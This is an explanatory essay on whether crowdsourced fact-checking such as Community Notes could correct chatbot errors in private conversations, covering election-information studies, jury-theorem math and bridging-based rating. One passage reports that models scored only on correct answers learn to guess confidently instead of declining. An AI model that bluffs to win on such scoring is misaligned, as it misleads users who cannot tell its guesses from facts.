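# Can crowdsourced fact-checking extend to private AI conversations?

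## What does it take to fact-check an AI conversation by crowd?

In crowdsourced fact-checking, many people who are not professional fact-checkers find, write or approve corrections. Volunteers have long done this on Wikipedia. The best-known example on social media is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), where contributors write short notes that add context to posts and rate each other's notes. Twitter launched it in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. YouTube, Meta and TikTok have since announced systems modelled on it (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, *Beyond Community Notes*, 2025).

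All of these systems correct public text, but AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer one person at a time, in conversations that other users cannot see. No second reader is there to object to a false answer, and it may never appear again in the same words. Whether a crowd can still correct the answer depends on what the crowd can see and who can pass the correction back.

### A wrong deadline in Arizona

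In June 2026, three researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, asked six AI models voting questions about ten US states. One question was about Arizonans who vote by mail and how long they have to fix a ballot signature that election officials cannot match to them. For the 2026 elections, the limit was five calendar days after Election Day. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that five of the six models gave an older rule, five business days, in English, Spanish or both. Election Day was Tuesday, November 3, so the correct deadline was Sunday, November 8, but the older rule put it on Tuesday, November 10. A voter who trusted the chatbot and called the county on Monday could have lost their vote.

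Suppose a voter in Phoenix got that answer in October. For strangers to correct it, someone would first have to notice that it was wrong. The voter would struggle to do so because they asked without knowing the answer, and nobody else has seen the response. Someone would then have to write a correction, which requires knowing about HB 2785, a state law that temporarily replaced the older deadline for the 2024 to 2026 elections. Other people would have to agree that the correction is right, since crowds make mistakes and a few members may want to mislead voters. Finally, the correction would have to reach the voter by Sunday, and also reach everyone else in Arizona who had received the old deadline in different wording.

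A crowd has four jobs: noticing an error, writing a correction, agreeing on it, and delivering it to the people who saw the error. On X, contributors notice doubtful posts in their own feeds, and other users can ask for a note on a post. A contributor writes the note, which at first only other contributors can see and rate. If the ratings meet the selection software's criteria, X shows the note under the post and every repost of it. According to Lloyd and colleagues, X and Meta also notify people who liked, reposted or replied to a post before its note appeared. Most proposed notes fail at the agreement stage, with about nine in ten never published because they get too few ratings or the raters don't reach a consensus.

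With chatbots, delivering a correction can fail even after the other jobs have gone well. Wedgewood Polls, a firm that surfaced in June 2026, published election polls that several polling websites added to their tables. In October, one of those websites, FiftyPlusOne, examined the firm's raw data and asked it for comment, and on October 20 the firm admitted to fabricating survey data. Another site, Decision Desk HQ, removed 17 of the firm's polls. By then, chatbots had already repeated the fake numbers. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) counts 869 answers that quoted them, across 15 races and on 83 of the 85 days monitored. Researchers' test questions produced those answers, but voters who asked the same questions presumably got the same numbers. Removing the fake polls from the tables can change what later users read, but it doesn't help someone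 who already read one in August.

### How a chatbot's answer comes about

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program first trained to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each word fragment), and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. This process repeats until the answer is complete, so the chatbot generates each answer instead of retrieving a stored one. Many chatbots can also search the web, in which case the software adds the results to the text that the model continues.

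This produces falsehoods in more than one way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the training text carries no labels marking statements as true or false. Models get spelling right because it follows regular patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none, so a model may make up a plausible date. The researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong.

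OpenAI says models guess partly because developers score them on tests that count only correct answers, which rewards guessing. On one set of factual questions, its o4-mini model declined to answer 1% of the time, was right 24% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right almost as often (22%) but declined 52% of the time and was wrong only 26% of the time. The difference matters for crowd fact-checking because a reader who sees a confident guess has no hint that anything needs checking.

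The Arizona deadline was a different sort of error, because the models gave a real but outdated rule. All six models had similarly mediocre accuracy on Arizona questions, from which de la Fuente and colleagues infer that up-to-date information was hard to find online.

Two people who ask a chatbot about the same thing will usually get differently worded answers, partly because of randomness and partly because they phrase the question differently. Increasingly, the chatbot also draws on what it has stored about each of them. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), which announces a new default model for ChatGPT, describes answers that use past chats, files and a connected Gmail account. In its example, a user who asks for a new tea shop gets an answer that mentions the shop they already go to and the kinds of tea they prefer. Answers about politics may vary in the same way. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking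 A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports on a research team that is studying such differences but considers it too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias.

Developers then train the model further on human feedback. Usually, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which answers people would prefer, and it scores new answers accordingly. This score is called the reward signal, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many people's judgments can therefore already change what a model produces, though whether thumbs-up clicks from ordinary users can do the same is a separate question. But this training changes the odds of future answers in general. It does not attach a correction to a particular false sentence or reach the person who already read it. It also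 rewards the answers people prefer, which need not be true.

### What a public post has and a private chat lacks

Everyone who sees a post on X sees the same words, so a note can be attached to it. In a private AI conversation, whether an error appears can depend on how the question is phrased. For example, Utah asks mail voters for four digits of an identification number, but in 2026 a ballot without them still counts if the signature is verified. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature fallback. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, 9 mentioned the four digits, and only 4 of those explained the fallback.

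A correction would therefore have to attach to a claim, however it is worded. This requires claim matching, which means recognising that two differently worded texts make the same claim. Claim matching should work much better for errors that many people receive, such as outdated rules and popular myths, than for facts that a model makes up on the spot, so crowds look better suited to the first kind. Models from five companies produced the same wrong deadline for Arizona, and one good note could have corrected it for all of their users. Kalai's three imaginary dissertations have nothing in common except the question that prompted them. A note would have to attach to that question, and someone would have to guess in advance that people would ask it.

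A public post also has many readers, and with thousands of them there is a fair chance that one knows better or has a motive to check. A chat has only one reader, who usually asked because they didn't know the answer. Some users do know the subject, such as a nurse who asks about a drug she gives every day, and a crowd system for chats would depend heavily on them.

Researchers who study crowdsourced notes also rely on a public record. X publishes its notes, its ratings and the code that selects between notes, which Meta, TikTok and YouTube do not. In the review by Lloyd and colleagues, all ten studies of a note system's impact used X's data, as did eight of the nine studies of how contributors behave. Private conversations leave no such record, so outsiders who want to know how often chatbots err have to ask them questions directly, as the Institute for Strategic Dialogue did 2,400 times.

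The last missing requirement is a group of raters with a visible history. The big platforms use bridging-based rating, which looks for approval of a note from contributors who have disagreed in the past, instead of simply counting votes. This requires many earlier ratings by the same people on the same notes. Chatbot users never rate the same thing. Each user rates answers that nobody else received, so no one can work out who tends to disagree with whom, even from a million thumbs-down clicks. To use bridging-based rating for chats, somebody would have to take claims out of the conversations and show each one to many raters.

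### Private from whom?

A conversation can be private from other users and still be open to the company that runs the model. Privacy from users and privacy from the company affect fact-checking quite differently.

Usually, the company can see at least some of what people write. Users flagged difficult conversations for factual errors, and when OpenAI tested its new default model on them, it counted 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than with the previous model. A company with access to millions of chats could in principle also notice that thousands of Arizonans were getting the same wrong deadline and send them all one correction. No outside crowd could do that without help. But everyone would have to trust the company's judgment about what is false, and crowd systems exist largely because many people don't trust platforms to make that judgment.

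Where the company cannot read the chats either, only the user can notice an error, and any correction has to reach the user's own device. Products may be moving somewhat in this direction. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese-language account of OpenAI's September launch event, lists OpenAI Private Intelligence, which allows safety review without storing content.

Users can give up some privacy and share a conversation, though others still may not see everything that shaped the answer. ChatGPT can show a user which saved memories and past chats it drew on, but OpenAI leaves that list out when the user shares the chat. This protects the user, and it may also prevent a stranger from working out why an answer went wrong.

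Chatbot errors about voting rules can be addressed without a crowd or access to chats. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now draws on deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles them with state and local officials and monitors changes. This is probably the better solution wherever an official answer exists, but no office maintains answers to most of the questions people ask chatbots.

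### How many people, how many errors

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. According to de la Fuente and colleagues, about a quarter of US adults use chatbots daily, and about a tenth use them to get news. If each of OpenAI's users asked one factual question a week and 1% of the answers were wrong, there would be 12 million wrong answers a week. The 1% rate is only an illustration, and measured error rates are higher on election questions, where most of the recent testing has taken place.

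The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good has monitored seven chatbots and AI search tools, and its founder presents the results through late October in Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a Forum AI study that asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) measured how often chatbots rejected false stories.

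| Test | What the chatbots had to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government, May | Questions about elections | Nearly 36% of answers had at least one factual error |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June | Voting questions in ten states, in English | 12% outdated or inaccurate, a further 16% incomplete |
| NPR, August | Questions built on false narratives | About three quarters correctly debunked |
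| Gardner, October | Questions about how to vote | 13.9% outdated or inaccurate; 5.9% could mislead a voter |

The two tests of voting questions agree fairly well, and much of the spread in the table must come from which questions were asked and how strictly the answers were graded. Products also differ widely. On voting questions in October, Gardner found that Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

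None of these percentages measures how often the public receives false answers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue chose its ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, which makes errors more likely. It asked each question once, without any chat history, whereas real users ask follow-up questions and use chatbots that have stored memories about them. It also reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the consumer apps' safeguards. The figures also become outdated quickly. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google AI before the 2026 midterms, finds that accuracy is improving but answers remain incomplete and inconsistent. An error rate alone does not show whether people would have been better served by another source. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich,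 told NPR that the comparison should be with search engines, which were never perfectly useful or neutral either.

For a crowd system, the largest gap in the tests is that they did not measure how many voters would have suspected an error without knowing the correct answer. The graders in Washington had the correct Arizona deadline in front of them when they marked the answers.

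## How well can ordinary people judge whether a statement is true?

Unlike those graders, members of a crowd would have to find the correct answer or guess, and most individuals are not very good at telling true claims from false ones. The case for crowds is that averaging can turn many mediocre judgments into a good one. This works only under certain conditions, several of which private chats don't meet.

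### Why averaging helps

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about juries. Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose each judge has the same probability *p* of choosing the right one. Suppose also that the judges are independent, so that one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. With an odd number of judges *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

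$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly *k* judges are right, and the sum covers every *k* that makes a majority. With three judges who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right in 21.6% of cases and exactly two in 43.2%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 25 such judges the majority is right about 85% of the time, and with 101 about 98%. In larger groups, the share of correct votes tends to be closer to 60%, so it is less likely to fall below half.

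The theorem also implies that on questions most people get wrong, a majority vote is less accurate than the average judge. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 25 is right about 15% of the time, and each extra pair of judges lowers that figure further.

In a private chat, only the user judges whether an answer is true. A user who is right 60% of the time will misjudge four answers in ten, with no other votes to correct the mistakes. If 25 such users judged each answer independently and the majority decided, the error rate would fall from 40% to about 15%.

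Independence is the harder condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that judges who vote in secret and never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they read the same reports and share the same assumptions. Suppose the available evidence is helpful on four questions out of five, and each judge is right 70% of the time on those. On the fifth, the evidence is misleading and each judge is right only 20% of the time. Each judge is then right 60% of the time on average. A majority of 25 judges gets almost all of the first kind right and almost none of the second, which makes about 79% overall, and adding more judges cannot raise this above 80%. The entry therefore accepts that larger groups tend to judge better but rejects Condorcet's conclusion that huge ones become infallible.

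The fake Wedgewood polls raised the misleading kind of question. Before October, 25 raters checking one of the firm's numbers could all have found it in the tables of several polling websites.

### Crowds against professional fact-checkers

Many claims are neither plainly true nor plainly false, so experimenters often ask people to rate accuracy on a scale. They then average the ratings and compare them with professionals' ratings, usually by calculating the correlation, *r*, which is 1 if the two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they have no linear relation.

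The best-known result in favour of crowds comes from Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*. They recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to rate the accuracy of 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Each participant read the headline and opening of 20 articles and spent about 36 seconds on each rating. Half the participants also saw who had published each article. Three professional fact-checkers researched the same articles in full, with up to 30 minutes for each.

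All three professional fact-checkers put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49.3% of the time, and their accuracy ratings correlated at 0.62 on average. The crowd did well by that standard. The average rating of eight laypeople, balanced between Democrats and Republicans and told who published each article, correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. With 22 laypeople, the correlation was 0.66. When one article was true and another was not, a crowd of 26 rated the true one higher 86% of the time.

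Allen and colleagues point out that individual participants often misjudged headlines even where the crowd as a whole did well. *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020) describes the same pattern. Individual workers agreed little with one another, but their combined judgments matched those of expert fact-checkers well.

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Moderating with the Mob*. They picked popular new articles from low-quality news sites (left-leaning, right-leaning and neither) and sent each one to professional fact-checkers and about 90 American adults. Everyone had to answer within 72 hours of publication, often before any fact-checking organisation had looked at the story. This produced 12,883 evaluations of 135 articles. The researchers treated the professionals' most common verdict as the right answer.

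*A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021) reports that the study's crowds were right less than 63% of the time when they went with their most common answer, whereas a single professional agreed with the other professionals 72.8% of the time. Limiting the crowd to people who knew a lot about politics raised its score to 64%. The best machine-learning models, which took the crowd's answers as input, reached 68%, compared with 69.4% for a professional on the same articles.

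### Why the two studies disagree

A third team, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), has done the most to explain the difference. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, they had new raters and four new journalists judge 368 articles drawn from both earlier collections.

They found that part of the gap comes from what the ratings were compared with. Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but each fact-checker with only one other. An average contains less noise than one person's ratings, so it is easier to match. Fifty laypeople do slightly worse than one professional at predicting a single fact-checker's ratings. However, 135 articles is a small sample. Resnick and colleagues put the margin of error on each accuracy score at about 8 percentage points either way, so a crowd and a journalist of equal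 skill could easily score 7 points apart.

The choice of articles matters too, though perhaps less than it first seems. Facebook's set included mainstream outlets, and Allen and colleagues kept only articles with a factual claim in the headline or opening. Sanderson and Tucker suspect that this selection made the task easier. When Resnick's team applied its own procedure to the articles from fringe sites, laypeople agreed less with the journalists. But the journalists also agreed less with each other, which suggests that these articles are harder for everyone to judge, and 19 or more laypeople still outperformed a panel of three journalists.

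Disagreement among professional fact-checkers also limits how well any crowd can score. In the Allen study, a crowd of 26 classified about 83% of articles correctly when the fact-checkers were unanimous and about 74% when they were not. A low score on the second group is weak evidence about the crowd's ability, because the fact-checkers themselves disagreed about those articles.

Timing is the one difference between the studies that nobody has ruled out as an explanation for their differing results. The Allen and Resnick teams both collected ratings weeks or months after publication, when raters might remember a debunking or find one with a quick search. Godel and colleagues collected theirs within three days. If timing is the main reason for their result, crowds should be better at judging a chatbot's answer when it repeats an old myth than when it misreports that morning's news.

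### What searching adds

Resnick and colleagues also tested whether raters improve if they look for evidence first. They randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to one of three tasks. The first group read the article and rated how misleading it was. The second also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found. The third looked through links that the second group had found instead of searching. In each group, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated every article.

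To score a panel, the researchers measured how well its average rating predicted the rating of a journalist who was not on it. They scored panels of journalists the same way, which shows how many laypeople it takes to replace them:

| What raters did | To match one journalist | To match two | To match three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the article only | 8 raters | more than 54 | more than 54 |
| Read it and searched for evidence | 4 raters | 8 raters | 16 raters |
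| Read it and looked at links others had found | 4 raters | 14 raters | more than 54 |

Searching helped a lot, and separate searches helped more than a shared set of links. This fits Condorcet's independence condition, since people who look at the same few pages tend to make the same mistakes. Liberals' and conservatives' average ratings correlated most when they shared links (0.90, against 0.88 with separate searches and 0.82 with neither), yet large panels were less accurate with shared links than with separate searches. So agreement across political lines, which bridging-based rating relies on, can increase even as accuracy falls.

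The raters who searched may have done better partly because they were more careful to begin with. The search task put more people off, so the researchers had to assign 2,185 workers to it to get 622 who qualified, compared with 1,530 for the reading task. On the political articles in Facebook's set, even 54 raters who searched did not match three journalists.

All of these studies use professional opinion as a stand-in for truth. Liberal raters agreed with the journalists more than conservative raters did, and Resnick and colleagues say their data can't show whether this reflects better judgment or a shared bias. The problem is smaller for a claim about a ballot deadline, which can be checked against a statute, than for an article about immigration.

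### Do readers believe a crowd's correction?

A correct verdict does little good if readers dismiss it because amateurs wrote it. Vu and Saling (2026), in *Trust the crowd*, showed 102 X users six invented posts about homelessness, four of them false. Participants rated how likely each post was to be true, saw a correction and then rated the post again. Half of the participants saw corrections that looked like Community Notes, and the other half saw corrections that looked like posts from Reuters Fact Check.

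Average belief in the false posts fell from 55.0 to 47.4 on a 100-point scale with the notes and from 55.4 to 49.2 with the Reuters posts. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The paper's subtitle calls crowd fact-checks "as effective" as expert ones, but a study with about 50 people per group is too small to support that claim. The results do suggest that readers don't reject a correction merely because a crowd wrote it. But both kinds of correction left people close to undecided, and because every participant saw one, some of the fall may come from asking the same question twice.

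The explanation in a note may matter more than who wrote it. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, a survey experiment with 1,810 Americans, people trusted notes more than flags that marked a post as misleading without saying why.

### One reader and a fluent answer

News articles give readers some clues to their accuracy, such as the publisher's name or a lurid headline, but a chatbot's wrong answers look much like its right ones. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can tell them apart. In June 2025 they showed 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of one question and its answer. The question was about a physics exercise, how to care for a snake plant, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure.

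Some participants saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one. The three wrong answers had serious errors. One recommended watering the plant every day and keeping it in direct sunlight, the opposite of what it needs. Another multiplied force by mass to get acceleration instead of dividing. The third gave a starting dose of labetalol that was five times too high.

Participants rated correct answers 3.78 on average and wrong answers 3.63, on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). This gap is tiny compared with how much ratings varied from person to person. A randomly chosen participant who saw a correct answer would give a higher rating than one who saw a wrong answer only about 55% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%.

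Averaging many people's ratings could make even a signal this weak useful. If the raters' errors were independent and the gap were the same for every question, the average of 26 raters would put the correct answer ahead about 72% of the time, and the average of 100 raters about 87%. A user judging alone in a private chat has only the 55% accuracy of a single rater.

The participants did care about accuracy. When the researchers revealed which answers were wrong, trust in those answers fell sharply. But the participants had not asked the questions themselves, and the task did not require them to look anything up, as they might have done at home. In a separate survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by the same team, about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time, most often by searching online. A similar share felt at least somewhat confident that they could judge an answer's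 accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the experiment's results.

Surveys can't show how often users miss errors, because people can only report the ones they noticed. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who used chatbots, 68% said they had come across made-up answers, 18% said they had not and 14% were unsure. One of the unsure wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected." Among those who had caught a chatbot making things up, 58% said they could tell from the poor quality, but that sign doesn't help people catch errors in answers that look sound.

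People whose job is to evaluate answers have similar trouble. In Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues' *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators scored answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features such as fluency and tidy structure, and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible.

### Confidence labels and source links

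Developers could help the lone reader by showing how reliable an answer is. Warren and colleagues call such signs factuality indicators and tested five kinds: a label reading high or low confidence, the same message in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons showing sources, and source icons with a sentence about how much experts or sources agreed. Some participants saw no indicator.

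After correction for the number of comparisons, no kind of indicator significantly changed how accurate people thought the answer was. But people rated answers marked as high confidence slightly more accurate (3.77) than those marked as low confidence (3.62). That gap is almost the same size as the gap between their ratings of correct and wrong answers, and the researchers found no sign that it depended on whether the answer was correct. So a "high confidence" label on a wrong answer could roughly cancel out whatever readers had noticed was wrong with it.

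Indicators are therefore only as good as the confidence estimates behind them, and people interpret them differently. Of the eight users the team interviewed, some took "85%" to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Interviewees preferred source links because they could inspect them, but some admitted they wouldn't do so when in a hurry.

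### People ask about what they don't know

Condorcet's *p* is the probability that a judge answers a given question correctly. In a chat, the user is the judge and also chooses the question, usually because they don't know the answer. Suppose 60% of Arizona voters could tell that "five business days" was wrong. Few of those voters would need to ask, so the people who do ask would come mainly from the other 40%, and their chance of spotting the error would be far lower than 60%.

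Pooling the reactions of everyone who asked would not solve this. These users are all likely to be uninformed about the same point and have just read the same confident answer, so they are neither competent nor independent. By Condorcet's theorem, when people are more likely to be wrong than right, as these users are, a bigger crowd is more likely to approve the mistake.

The evidence on this selection problem is indirect, and the problem has exceptions. Some people use a chatbot for work they know well. Others are testing it, which about 40% of the users in Warren's survey gave as a reason for double-checking answers. One of Ryser's respondents claimed never to trust ChatGPT on important questions in fields they knew nothing about, but relied heavily on it for everyday questions and purchases. These users are better able to catch errors, but they are a minority and are not the users most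 at risk.

The crowd experiments avoided the problem by assigning articles to raters, who had no reason to know unusually little about them. A system for chats would similarly have to send claims to people who hadn't asked the question.

The user who asked the question can still contribute a suspicion that the answer is wrong. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) examined why an earlier attempt to teach people where GPT-3.5-turbo tends to fail had not helped them answer test questions with the model's help. One reason is that a person can correctly distrust an answer and still not know the right one. Their own user study measured whether people could predict when a model would be wrong, and the teaching did help with that. In a crowd system that skill would be enough, because somebody else could do the checking.

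Such teaching works only if a model's failures follow a pattern simple enough to remember. On a set of school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues looked for topics on which a model got at least a third of the answers wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such topics, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. Both models are old, but if the trend has held, users of current models have fewer simple warnings to learn, and those warnings cover a smaller share of the errors.

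### Which AI errors a crowd could judge

Crowds look most useful for public facts that anyone can check, such as voting rules, dates, prices, what a law says or whether a quotation is real. The Arizona deadline is one of these facts, but many raters would probably have found the same outdated pages as the chatbots. To get it right, a few raters would have had to read the statute itself, and the others would have needed a way to see what those few had found before reaching a verdict.

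Specialist claims are harder to judge. Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment*, had journalism students and freelance workers rate the credibility of 50 articles about climate and the environment. The average of about 15 raters correlated at 0.9 with journalists' ratings but at only 0.7 with climate scientists' ratings. The journalists weighed the publication's reputation, while the scientists looked at the article's evidence and accuracy. Laypeople find a newspaper's reputation far easier to judge than a climate model, but they can't use reputation to tell one chatbot answer from another, because every answer comes from the same source.

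Ordinary people can check some medical claims but not others. A careful layperson could look up the usual starting dose of labetalol in published drug information and see that 500 mg is wrong. But judging whether 100 mg is safe for a particular patient takes a doctor or pharmacist with access to the patient's records, because it depends on the patient's other drugs and illnesses.

Personal answers can be hard for strangers to judge even when no expertise is needed. If a chatbot tells a user that they can afford a flat, or that a friend's message sounds angry, a stranger would need to know about the user's finances or the history of the friendship to say whether the chatbot is right. More raters would not help, because they would all be missing the same information.

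Even a checkable fact can depend on context that a short verdict leaves out. For example, a note that calls "five business days" false is correct under Arizona's temporary rule, but it will be wrong in 2027 unless legislators extend that rule.

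## How do bridging-based rating algorithms decide which corrections to show?

A system would need a rule for deciding whether enough people approved of a note about the Arizona deadline before showing it to a voter. Twitter began with the simplest rule, which is to count votes. In the Birdwatch pilot, a note succeeded if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". But a group that supplies most of the raters can reach 84% on its own, so this rule lets that group publish its own notes and block the other side's.

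Twitter replaced the rule with bridging-based rating on 28 February 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). The new software used matrix factorization, which describes a table of ratings with a few numbers for each rater and each rated item. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) recounts that the technique became famous through a competition to predict how people would rate films, which Netflix ran so that it could match films to each viewer's taste. Twitter used the same mathematics for nearly the opposite purpose, to find notes that people liked whatever their taste.

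### The four parts of a rating

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the method, which they had developed at Twitter. A rating counts as 1 if the rater found the note helpful and 0 if not. (X now also has "somewhat helpful", which counts as 0.5.) The software predicts the rating that rater *u* will give note *n* as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The general mean, *μ*, reflects how readily raters as a whole call notes helpful. The rater intercept, *i<sub>u</sub>*, is higher for raters who approve of most notes and lower for harsh ones. The note intercept, *i<sub>n</sub>*, measures how helpful raters find the note beyond what their leniency and viewpoints explain, and it serves as the note's score.

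The last term accounts for viewpoint by multiplying the rater's factor, *f<sub>u</sub>*, by the note's factor, *f<sub>n</sub>*. This raises the predicted rating when the two factors have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ.

The software works out the factors from the ratings alone, without being given anyone's politics. The signs are arbitrary, so +1 means neither left nor right. The disagreement doesn't have to be political. Meta's *Community Notes* page introduces the idea with three people who watch the same sports videos and rate notes on them. A rater could have several factors, one for each kind of disagreement, but Wojcik and colleagues found that a second factor barely improved the predictions, so they used only one.

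To fit the model, the software starts with rough guesses for all these numbers, compares the predicted ratings with the real ones, and adjusts the numbers in small steps to make the following total as small as possible:

$$E + \lambda_i I + \lambda_f F$$

Here *E* is the sum of the squared prediction errors, *I* is the sum of the squares of the general mean and all the intercepts, and *F* is the sum of the squares of all the factors. The terms with *I* and *F* are regularisation, a penalty on numbers far from zero, and each *λ* sets the strength of its penalty. Without these penalties, the model would fit chance clicks with extreme numbers, because many notes have few ratings. In the pilot, half of all notes had four ratings or fewer.

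The penalties also produce much of the bridging effect. Wojcik and colleagues set the intercept penalty, *λ<sub>i</sub>*, to 0.15 and the factor penalty, *λ<sub>f</sub>*, to 0.03, so an intercept is penalized five times as heavily as a factor of the same size. The model therefore attributes approval to shared viewpoint wherever it can, and a note gets a high intercept only from approval that viewpoint can't explain.

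### Two notes with 80% approval

Suppose ten people rate two notes. Eight of them have a factor of +1 and two have a factor of −1. To keep the arithmetic short, we set the general mean and the rater intercepts to zero and leave out the penalties.

| | Helpful votes from the eight | Helpful votes from the two | Total approval | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 | 0 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
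| Note B | 6 | 2 | 80% | −0.125 | 0.875 |

The best fit predicts each camp's actual approval rate. For note A, the eight all approve, so the intercept plus the factor must equal 1. The two both disapprove, so the intercept minus the factor must equal 0. Both numbers are therefore 0.5. For note B, the sum must be 0.75 and the difference 1, so the intercept is 0.875 and the factor is −0.125.

Counting votes can't distinguish these notes, and the 84% rule would have rejected both. Here the intercept is the midpoint between the two camps' approval rates, regardless of their sizes, so the two raters in the small camp together count as much as the eight in the large one.

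Adding the penalties from the 2022 paper, with the raters' numbers held fixed, lowers the intercepts only slightly, to about 0.49 and 0.85. The penalties matter much more when one camp doesn't rate a note. If the eight all approve of a third note and the other two never rate it, any intercept and factor that add up to about 1 will fit the ratings, so the approval could be entirely due to quality or entirely due to viewpoint. Because intercepts are penalized five times as heavily, the total penalty is smallest with an intercept of about 0.17 and a factor of about 0.83, which gives a note with unanimous praise from only one side a low score.

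These scores can't be compared with X's thresholds because the general mean in real data is well above zero. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) reports a general mean of 0.585 from fitting the model to ratings from 2024.

### From a score to a visible note

In the 2022 version, a note with an intercept of at least 0.40 received the label "currently rated helpful" and could appear under the post. A note at −0.08 or below was "currently rated not helpful", and notes in between needed more ratings. Wojcik and colleagues set the upper threshold high because they thought publishing a bad note would do more damage than missing a good one.

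The software fitted the model twice. After the first round, it checked how often each rater's early ratings had matched the provisional labels, and it dropped anyone who matched less than 66% of the time. It also dropped people whose own notes had done badly. The second round used the remaining data, about half of the raters and half of the ratings. The filter removes careless raters, but it can also exclude someone who kept disagreeing with the others for good reasons.

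X has since added further conditions. Notes now generally need at least 10 ratings to appear and at least 5 to be labelled not helpful, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). X's *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025) describes separate versions of the model for regions where the programme is new and for particular topics. It also describes a rule under which a note must meet a stricter standard, or may not appear at all, if many of the raters who mark it as incorrect would not be expected to object to it. In March 2025, X was also delaying every successful note by at least 30 minutes, and by up to three hours if a second model predicted that the note would lose its helpful status as more ratings came in.

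### Why ratings of private answers don't work

Bridging needs several ratings for each note, from raters who have rated some of the same notes and who disagree with each other in consistent ways. Private answers have no raters in common, so bridging fails on them.

Suppose a million chatbot users each rate only the answers they receive, and someone assigns every user a viewpoint and a leniency at random. Each answer has one rating and its own intercept, so the model can fit every rating exactly by adjusting the intercepts, whatever the random assignment. The ratings therefore contain no information about who disagrees with whom. With penalties added, the software would still produce a viewpoint factor for every user, but only the penalties would favour one set of factors over another.

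X ignores new raters until they have made ten ratings. According to Community Notes' *Contributor Scores* page, it needs these to assess how similarly a newcomer and other users rate notes. That comparison requires notes that others have rated too, so more clicks from the same users wouldn't help without this overlap.

Raters can have few rated notes in common. The data that Goyal and colleagues used contain about 45 million ratings by 412,381 raters on 365,431 notes, mostly about politics. The average rater therefore rated about 109 notes, or 0.03% of the total. Two raters with no notes in common can still be compared if a third person has rated some notes with each of them. Private answers don't allow even this indirect comparison.

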